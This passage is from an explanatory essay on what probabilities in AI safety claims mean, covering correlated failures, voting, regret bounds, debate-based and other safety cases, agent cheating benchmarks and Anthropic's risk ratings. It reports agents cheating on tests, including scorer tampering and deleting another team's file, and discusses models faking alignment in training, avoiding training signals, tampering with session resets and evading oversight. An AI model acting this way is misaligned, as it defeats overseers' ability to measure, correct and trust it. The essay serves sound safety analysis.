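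Strigini and Povyakalo note that the people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers, make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. Even someone who made many forecasts would struggle to judge the probabilities of very rare events. If a forecaster gave each model a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe when the true rate was one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe.

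Calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If 1% of models are dangerous, a forecaster who gives every model a 1% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method on smaller and more common disasters. A method that predicts how often a model gives mildly harmful answers can quickly build a track record. That record is evidence about catastrophes only if catastrophes arise in much the same way as the milder failures, which is doubtful for a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

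Even an endless series of forecasts wouldn't be enough to test how well a method predicts a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nobody would be left to record one, so any forecasters still alive would have no such catastrophe on record, whether or not their methods were good.

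## How repeated use changes the risk under each reading

A developer who accepts a one-in-a-million risk per query will normally let the model answer far more than one query, and may run thousands of copies of it at once. If each use fails with a known probability p, independently of the others, the model gets through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. So

Pr(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

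If p is unknown but the same for every use, each possible value of p gives its own answer, and the overall chance is their average:

Pr(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

E is the average over the possible values of p, weighted by their probabilities. The averaging comes after the power because the same unknown p applies to all n uses. In general, averaging over anything the uses share comes after the power, while averaging over anything drawn anew for each use comes before it.

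| Reading | What changes between uses | Chance of at least one failure in n uses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input risk | sampling | 1 − (1 − q(θ, x))^n |
| Model risk | sampling, input | 1 − (1 − p(θ))^n |
| Recipe risk, one model for all uses | sampling, input | 1 − average over runs of (1 − p(θ))^n |
| Recipe risk, a new model for each use | sampling, input, training run | 1 − (1 − R)^n |
| Degree of belief about one model | sampling, input | 1 − average over beliefs of (1 − p)^n |
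| Attacker repeating the best input | sampling | 1 − (1 − max q(θ, x))^n |

Both formulas give R for a single use, so whether the recipe supplies one model or a new one each time affects the risk only from the second use onward.

The same distinction arises in tests of AI agents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the ordinary success rate and the share of tasks on which every repeated run succeeds. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Their success rates are equal, but over ten runs the first agent succeeds every time on only about 35% of tasks, and the second on 90%.

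### A shared rate that nobody knows

Suppose one developer knows that its model fails once in a million uses. Another developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model fails once in 100,000 uses and a 90% chance that it never fails. Both models have an expected failure rate of one in a million.

| | Known rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the next use | one in a million | one in a million |
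| At least one failure in 1,000 uses | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one failure in a million uses | 63% | 10% |
| At least one failure in 10 million uses | 99.995% | 10% |
| At least five failures in a million uses | 0.4% | 9.7% |

Uncertainty about a shared failure rate p never raises the chance of at least one failure above what it would be if p were known to equal its average, m. The chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which curves upward in p, so its average is at least (1 − m)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at most 1 − (1 − m)^n, which it reaches when the rate is known. It is at least m, which it reaches when the model either always fails or never fails.

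A developer who wants an upper bound on the chance of any failure can therefore put the average rate into the simple formula and ignore the uncertainty. The bound may be very loose, and it holds only if the average accounts for the possibility that the safety argument is wrong.

Both developers expect one failure in a million uses, but the second expects failures to come together, about ten if there are any at all. Nuclear engineers have to correct for this when they calculate how likely several parts are to fail at once. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two identical valves in a system that fails only if neither opens. The average estimate of a valve's failure probability is 0.0015, and squaring it gives a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ that both fail. But engineers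 estimate both probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. The correct figure is the average of the squared probability, 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.7 times as high.

The algebra is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs, but the variance here comes from the engineers' uncertainty about the failure rate, not from some inputs being harder than others. Drouin and colleagues add that the error grows with the number of identical parts. The error can also make analysts miss a danger completely, because they usually drop combinations of failures that seem too unlikely to matter, for example those below 10⁻⁹ per year. A simulation can avoid the error by drawing one failure rate in each round and using it for all the identical parts.

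A thousand copies of a model that each answer 1,000 queries amount to a million uses of one set of weights, so the second developer's 10% applies. If the developer instead used 1,000 separately trained models, each with its own independent 10% chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one failure would rise to 63%, but the chance of five or more would fall to about 0.4%. For real models trained with one recipe, the chances would lie between these two cases, since Chang and colleagues found that such models' failures are correlated. Even when the failure rate is known exactly, copies can fail together if they all receive the same bad input at the same moment.

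An uncertain rate also makes a long record without failures less surprising. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies this effect in models that try the same problem repeatedly, where the event is a success instead of a catastrophe. On any one problem, the chance of no success yet falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over problems of different difficulty, it can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, if enough problems have success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same pattern from the formula for an unknown p.

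If a model with a known failure rate has a 50% chance of completing some number of uses without failing, its chance of completing 100 times as many is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the rate is uncertain, and the probability that it lies below r is proportional to √r when r is small, then 100 times as many uses make a record without failures only about ten times less likely.

### The circuit that is right 51% of the time

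Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, calls an artificial general intelligence "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He defends this seemingly very low standard by comparing the system to a probabilistic circuit, a device that uses random numbers and sometimes gives the wrong answer. If someone has a circuit that is right 51% of the time, he says, it is probably not hard to make it right much more often.

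The usual way to make a circuit's answer more reliable is to run it many times and take the majority answer. If a circuit is right 51% of the time, 13,500 independent runs give 6,885 right answers on average, 135 more than half. The standard deviation is about 58, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls at least 2.3 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 1%.

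The calculation works because the circuit's errors come from random numbers it draws afresh on each run. If the 49% instead expresses doubt about one fixed model, the same error could occur in every run. Suppose there is a 51% chance that training gave a model the intended goal and a 49% chance that it gave the model a harmful one. All 13,500 copies have the same goal, so the majority has a 51% chance of being right.

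Political theorists know the first calculation as the Condorcet jury theorem: a large enough jury is almost always right if its jurors are independent and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who depend on shared evidence. That evidence may mislead all of them, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Adding jurors corrects individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence but can't correct the evidence itself, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For copies of a model, the shared weights correspond to the shared evidence.

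There are cases between these extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth. If c is the average correlation between errors, the number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c at 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 1/c, or 3.3. For Soares's circuit to give the equivalent of 13,500 independent votes, c would have to be below one in 13,500. The paper also tests whether assigning different problem-solving strategies to a model's attempts makes them less alike, and concludes that it doesn't.

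Voting can even make a correct answer less likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Taking the most common answer instead of a single one lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains on questions where voting helped outweighed the losses on the others.

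Unlike current leading models, neither of these models reasons at length before answering, and reasoning may strengthen the effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode on and off while keeping the weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right when the model reasons.

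If the 49% is a recipe risk, meaning that about half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, the developer could in principle train 13,500 models and have them vote. But voting would work only if the runs went wrong independently, and the developer would be running about 6,600 dangerous models.

This reading is unfair to Soares, who is talking about engineering and doesn't mention voting. The full claim is about an AI powerful enough to end the period in which AI threatens human survival. Soares argues that anyone who can build one with less than a 50% chance of disaster has probably solved most of the alignment problem already, so the remaining improvements should be comparatively easy.

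Whether that is right depends on where the 49% comes from. If most of it comes from known faults, the developer can work through them. If it comes from doubt about whether the whole approach produces the intended goals, more work on the same approach may not reduce that doubt, and the developer needs new evidence or a different approach. The comparison with a circuit makes the first case seem more natural, because a circuit's builder already knows that the circuit is right more often than not.

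### When an average error rate is enough

A developer doesn't have to eliminate every error if no single error does much damage. Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This holds only if the system can't corrupt its own training or seize control of resources before the developers can correct it.

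Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt Christiano's formal definition. It compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and asks for a total shortfall, or regret, of at most

O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the system is aligned from then on.
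- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The developers can train on everything up to one decision before the system has to make the decision k steps later.
- O means "up to a constant factor".

The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The √T means total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero.

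Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant factor is 1. Over a million decisions, the regret is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million, it is at most $1 million, or one cent per decision. But if a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is the value of everything, and the bound only limits the system's loss to some multiple of that.

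The √T comes from online learning, the mathematical study of systems that learn while in use. The proof assumes that the training objective is perfect and that the loss function is convex, roughly a single valley with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet the second condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice but doesn't have a proof. Even when stakes are low, a long series of small changes that nobody understands could add up to a disaster.

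### A safety case that allows for some errors

Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketch how a developer could argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. They focus on sabotage, such as faking experimental data. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and starts again from a clean state.

The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The safety case makes four claims:

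1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the share of mistakes below ε, which is slightly larger than ε′.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

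The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Since nobody can tell which mistakes the judge would miss, Buhl and colleagues treat every mistake as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it. The agent is then safe if it is very unlikely to make Z mistakes in one session.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the system produces a million outputs. On average, 100 will be bad. If Z is 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least 1,000 bad outputs is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. If Z is 1, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^1,000,000, which differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need an ε of one in 100 million.

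These results also depend on what the error rate means:

| Meaning of "one in 10,000" | Chance of at least 1 bad output | Chance of at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 of the million outputs are bad | not limited | zero |
| Each output has that chance of being bad, independently | practically 100% | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ |
| The average over the rates that the model might have | at least 0.01% | up to 10% |

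The 10% again comes from Markov's inequality, because if the average is 100 bad outputs, the chance of 1,000 or more is at most a tenth. The actual chance can be close to that limit. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the model's error rate is 11 in 10,000, and otherwise the rate is zero. The average rate is then just under one in 10,000, and the chance of at least 1,000 bad outputs is about 9%. A developer who needs the tiny probability in the middle row therefore has to show that this model has a low error rate, not that similar models have a low rate on average.

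Sessions also have to be independent. Suppose the million outputs come from 100 sessions of 10,000 each, and ten bad actions are enough for sabotage. The chance that any single session contains ten is about one in 9 million, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about one in 90,000. But if bad actions in different sessions can add up, the expected total is about 100, and the system is practically certain to reach ten.

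Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data center to keep the sessions apart. They acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset. It might also coordinate across sessions without sending messages, because every session uses the same model and could arrive at the same plan.

In a footnote, they combine the error rate with Christiano's bound to get a regret of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term is there because debate doesn't provide a perfect training objective. It grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision levels off at around ρε′ instead of shrinking toward zero.

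Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause great harm. The fourth claim is then false by definition. The third fails too, because retraining after a mistake comes too late, and the developer would need some other assurance that the system hadn't just pretended to be aligned during training. One idea is to apply the training to actions the system proposes, before it carries any of them out. They think this might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth. They also suggest, with little confidence, that the mistakes that get through might tend to be minor, since people may be better at noticing serious errors.

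They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, even in low-stakes settings. The first claim is a particular problem because a model could avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

When one bad action is enough, a developer needs a limit on the total chance of catastrophe, not on the average per decision. This is why Plaut and colleagues multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round:

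μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's payoff in round t, μₜ, is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is therefore its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, even if the rounds aren't independent. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of its own.

Online learning usually aims for an average regret that shrinks toward zero, but this is far too weak to prevent catastrophe. Suppose an agent acts for T rounds and has a 1/√T chance of catastrophe in each. The chance per round goes to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds it is 1%, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero.

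The agent can't achieve this by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates why with an agent that must choose between two untried actions without knowing that one leads to permanently high rewards ("Heaven") and which one leads to permanently low rewards ("Hell"). Some earlier theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does in the situations it gets itself into. An agent that chose Hell then counts as successful, because no other action there would earn it higher rewards.

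Asking a mentor solves the problem only if the answers also apply to cases the agent hasn't asked about. The main result has these conditions:

- The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some fixed positive level. Plaut and colleagues think it should be close to 1 in practice.
- What is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If the agent copies the mentor's action from input x′ when it faces x, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. They give the example of a doctor who ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which suggests that a 3.1 mm spot is probably harmless too.
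- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated on a few possibilities.

The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers that weight when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It queries the mentor at random from time to time, and always does so when the current input is far from every input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm would otherwise take. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and querying on unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

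Under these conditions, the total regret and the share of rounds spent asking both go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. If it takes m numbers to describe an input, the upper bound on the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2m+1)), and the upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)). The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing an input | Increase in rounds that halves the regret limit | Share of a million rounds spent asking |
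|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 10% |
| 10 | 2 million times | 72% |

A language model's input takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so an agent that met only this guarantee could ask for help on almost every input for as long as anyone used it.

The assumption about similar inputs is also doubtful for language models. Angell and colleagues raised one model's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19% just by rewording a question. L would have to be very large under any distance measure that treats the two wordings as close. The algorithm doesn't need the value of L, but it needs a distance measure under which similar inputs carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether the standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs provide such a measure.

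## What published safety claims assert

Most published claims about the safety of AI models are either rates, which come from counting what a model did in tests, or ratings such as "low risk". Ratings are judgments, often about a harm that has never happened.

### Rates from tests

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

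The model's weights and the list of scenarios are fixed. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, so sampling is random. The figure is therefore a model risk, p(θ), measured for cheating instead of catastrophe, with a D that makes each of the 25 scenarios equally likely.

Someone also has to judge what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

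An average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in one run out of 125 in every scenario, or that it cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. The difference would matter to a company whose work resembles that one scenario.

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for the 4.1% score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An interval like this can reflect variation across repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios, or across other scenarios that Gray Swan might have written. Only the second kind, which is normally wider, gives evidence about tasks outside the test.

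Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave. In the November 2026 contest, 157,308 of 5.7 million messages (2.8%) succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Neither figure measures the risk from ordinary users or the worst case over inputs. The 2.8% depends on how often participants re-sent a prompt that had already worked.

Journalists can lose the unit when they report such figures. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which can't be true as written because 94.3% of 15 is 14.1, not a whole number. The figure is probably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a single attempt would then succeed about 17% of the time.

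### Three figures for cheating on similar tests

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, contrasts three measurements of cheating on cybersecurity tests:

| Study | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | logs from the Cybench test |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | successful attempts |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% | successful attempts |

Kouremetis calls the last figure the "ground truth" and the others far too low. Part of the gap comes from different denominators. In Kouremetis's experiment, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating. So they passed by cheating in 15.4% of all attempts, or 37.1% of successful ones. The studies also used different models and tasks.

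Instructions also affected how often models cheated, even with the weights unchanged. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, and the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest. Four models cheated more when told not to, but some of those increases could be luck, because each combination of model, task and instructions was run only once, for 1,518 runs in total.

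NIST is more careful about its own figures. It had people confirm every case of cheating it reported, but acknowledges that its software may have missed others. It tells readers to treat the figures as detections by its current tool, not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

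| Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, models in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | "very low" |
| Axios, on Anthropic's August 2026 report | "low" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | "low" |
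| Mowshowitz, on Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | "low" |

The August report covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low" in June, and a more capable internal model. Mythos 5 had not been trained further, but its rating went up because Anthropic had learned of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

That alone doesn't prove the rating is a degree of belief, because an estimate of a frequency can also rise with new evidence. But Anthropic attributes the change to "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", and greater uncertainty can change a belief about a fixed model without changing how often the model fails.

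Another rating changed because Anthropic discovered a danger that had already existed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after it found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

The summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, originally rated the misalignment risk "low" by mistake. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the rating to "very low" to match a later section. An outsider could probably have caught the error only by noticing that the two sections disagreed.

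### The grounds for a rating

The 186-page August report does not derive its rating from one test or one calculation. It divides misalignment into types, and for each type it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely Anthropic is to stop it. The most worrying type is "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", in which a model has bad aims in most situations and nobody has noticed. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely" on four grounds:

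| Ground | Conclusion from this ground | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely | other models |
| Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | somewhat unlikely | other training runs |
| The training processes behind these models | somewhat unlikely | the recipe |
| The alignment assessment | unlikely | tests of the models themselves |

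The first claim is about a reference class of earlier models, the second and third are about what training tends to produce, and the fourth is about how two particular models behaved in tests, so no single frequency covers all four. An analyst can still combine them, but only by asking how much each should change a belief about those two models.

The four grounds together are stronger than any one alone only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose an analyst starts at 50%, and each ground alone would lower this to 10%. If the grounds were independent, all four together would lower it to about 0.015%. But most of them depend on Anthropic noticing misbehavior when it happens, which is why the report first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around its oversight. If there is a 5% chance that the models do have them, and the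 four grounds would then be worthless, the analyst's probability is about 2.5%, nearly all of it from that 5% chance.

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's words can't be converted into them. Mowshowitz describes the company's process as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", but he thinks it usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

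Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology results is more specific. Graders estimated that work by teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this was not enough to put Mythos 5.2 in a higher risk category. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have been enough. Without that threshold, the measurements only inform the decision.

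### What outside reviewers dispute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In November 2026 it said the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the pace at about 1.9 times normal, and potentially up to 3 times.

The disagreement is about how much AI has sped up the work, not about the frequency of catastrophes or the overall rating. Researchers can estimate the speed-up from data, though they also have to judge how fast the work would have gone without AI. The speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's best estimate is just below the threshold, but its range extends well above it.

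Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic again decided, for Mythos 5.2, that it had not reached the threshold. On November 10, the day after the model's release, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Regulators accept judgements of this kind too. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate the probability and severity of harm from the most serious risks, but they may give the estimate in words. A developer can therefore answer "unlikely" without specifying what is treated as random.

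### A threshold for a period of use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt the idea to catastrophic risks from AI. Its definition requires the estimated probability that the AI systems will cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window" to be below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

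This gives the probability a unit, which most ratings lack. It covers everything that the developer deploys during the window, including millions of copies of a model, the software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer would build the case in six steps:

1. Define the whole system and where it will operate.
2. Turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the weights leaving the company's servers.
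3. Justify assumptions about the setting, such as customers obeying the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as an agent together with the program that monitors it.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause one of the outcomes by itself.
6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

The developer can attach a probability to each part of the argument and combine them into an overall estimate. If 20 subsystems each have at most a 0.004% chance of causing a catastrophe alone, the chance that at least one does is at most 0.08%, whether or not their failures are related. With an overall limit of 0.1%, that leaves 0.02% for catastrophes caused by interactions between subsystems.

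The threshold applies to one window, so a developer who meets it exactly every year for ten years could have nearly a 1% chance of catastrophe over that period. Clymer and colleagues also recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, since 0.1% might be tolerable for an accident that kills a few dozen people but not for humanity losing control of its future.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use, which differ in how they treat the model's inputs. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, so the claim covers the worst case. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model and its users did their best to cause harm. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's good behavior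 in tests, so it is vulnerable to distribution shift and to "black swans", the rare failing inputs that tests miss. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisors that have themselves been justified by a trustworthiness argument.

The 0.1% is hard to read as a failure rate because each window happens only once, with particular models in a particular year. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines the argument. That makes sense if the number depends on what people know, because the system might not have changed since the auditors approved it.

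### Probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

A safety case can state a probability, but the reader also needs to know how confident to be in that statement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine all day tomorrow, and past forecasts of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. That 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting process, and the prediction could contain a separate probability.

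They write the relation as

P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf)

P_dss is the degree of belief that the deployed system will be safe. P_c is the probability of safety given in the claim, and P_conf is the confidence in the argument for the claim. If a developer makes a strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", P_c is 1 but P_conf may be fairly low. The developer can be more confident in a weaker claim, such as "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%".

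Barrett and colleagues leave f general. The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments is one way to fill it in. If s is the probability that the system is safe even though the argument is unsound, then

P_dss = P_c × P_conf + s × (1 − P_conf)

Suppose the developer is 90% confident in the strong claim and 97% confident in the weaker one, for which P_c is 99%. If an unsound argument meant certain disaster, s would be 0, and P_dss would be 90% for the strong claim and 96% for the weaker one. If s is 99.9%, the strong claim has the higher P_dss, at 99.99% compared with 99.03% for the weaker one. Which claim is better for the developer therefore depends on s, and there is usually little evidence about s.

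### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues estimate P_conf using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. In this method, confidence is explicitly a degree of belief. Barrett and colleagues apply it to an inability argument about cyberattacks, whose main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two supporting claims are that the system wouldn't help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

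They calculated the confidence for a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which have to be right. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

If seven components are independent, 99.3% confidence in each gives only about 95% confidence overall. A second method adds the seven doubts of 0.7% to get 4.9%, so overall confidence is at least 95.1% even if the components are not independent.

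A complete safety case has many more components. If there are 100, each with 99.3% confidence, the product is about 50%. The table gives the confidence each component would need.

| Overall confidence | With 7 components | With 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| 99.9% | 99.986% | 99.999% |
| 99.9999% | 99.999986% | 99.999999% |

Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be very hard to reach for components that involve predictions, such as what attackers will be able to do with a model next year. They leave open whether any realistic method could provide the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

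The bottom row is somewhat too pessimistic as a target, because an unsound argument doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the argument is unsound, 99.99% confidence in the argument keeps that part of the risk to one in a million. With seven components, each would still need about 99.9986% confidence.

Several independent arguments for the same claim could also help, as they did in assessing the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Barrett and colleagues suggest investigating this, and also stating the probability in the claim itself so that the argument has to justify it directly. In some industries, a developer can instead show that it followed a standard specifying how much testing and analysis a given level of risk requires. Such a standard exists for aircraft software but not for the most advanced AI models.

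### Language models as the panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues base their confidence in each component on the estimated probability of "defeaters", which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument if correct. They get these estimates from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts usually give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In their version, language models play all the experts.

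The main advantage is that outsiders can repeat the procedure and read the reasons behind each estimate, which is difficult with a panel of people. Repeating it shows whether the answer is stable, but not whether it is correct. A panel of copies of one model would share that model's mistakes, and any panel could share blind spots with the model it is assessing.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult but that trying improves the safety case. Developers have to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and the researchers want outsiders whose job is to find flaws to take part. They would prioritize doubts by how much each could lower the overall confidence, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. Rough numbers may be good enough for setting these priorities even if nobody should trust the final confidence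 figure of 95%.

### Whether a claim about a catastrophe can be a frequency

In principle, a claim about a one-time catastrophe need not express a degree of belief. A model from Recipe A fails only through random sampling, at a known rate, so its chance of causing a catastrophe in a year of use would be a frequency even if the catastrophe could happen only once.

Nobody has measured the rate of the catastrophes that published safety claims address. Much of the concern is also about models that either have a dangerous aim or don't. For such a model, a 2% risk is a degree of belief, like the probability that a coin already tossed but still covered shows heads.

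The best alternative reading is that testers only report rates under stated conditions and leave any broader conclusions to the reader. This fits NIST's warning about its figures and describes Gray Swan's tracker fairly. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios can be correct whatever the model does in other scenarios. Faisal accordingly warns that a low cheating score is "no safety certificate". On this reading, it would be unfair to criticize testers for failing to bound a risk they never claimed to bound.

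But readers who are deciding whether to use a model still have to draw the inference. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes one version of it, that such a model is likely to do worse when more is at stake. That may well be true, but it is a belief about how behavior carries over from one setting to another, and the 25 scenarios don't test it. The alternative reading also doesn't fit Anthropic's ratings, because Anthropic draws the inference itself.

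### One rating with its probability space

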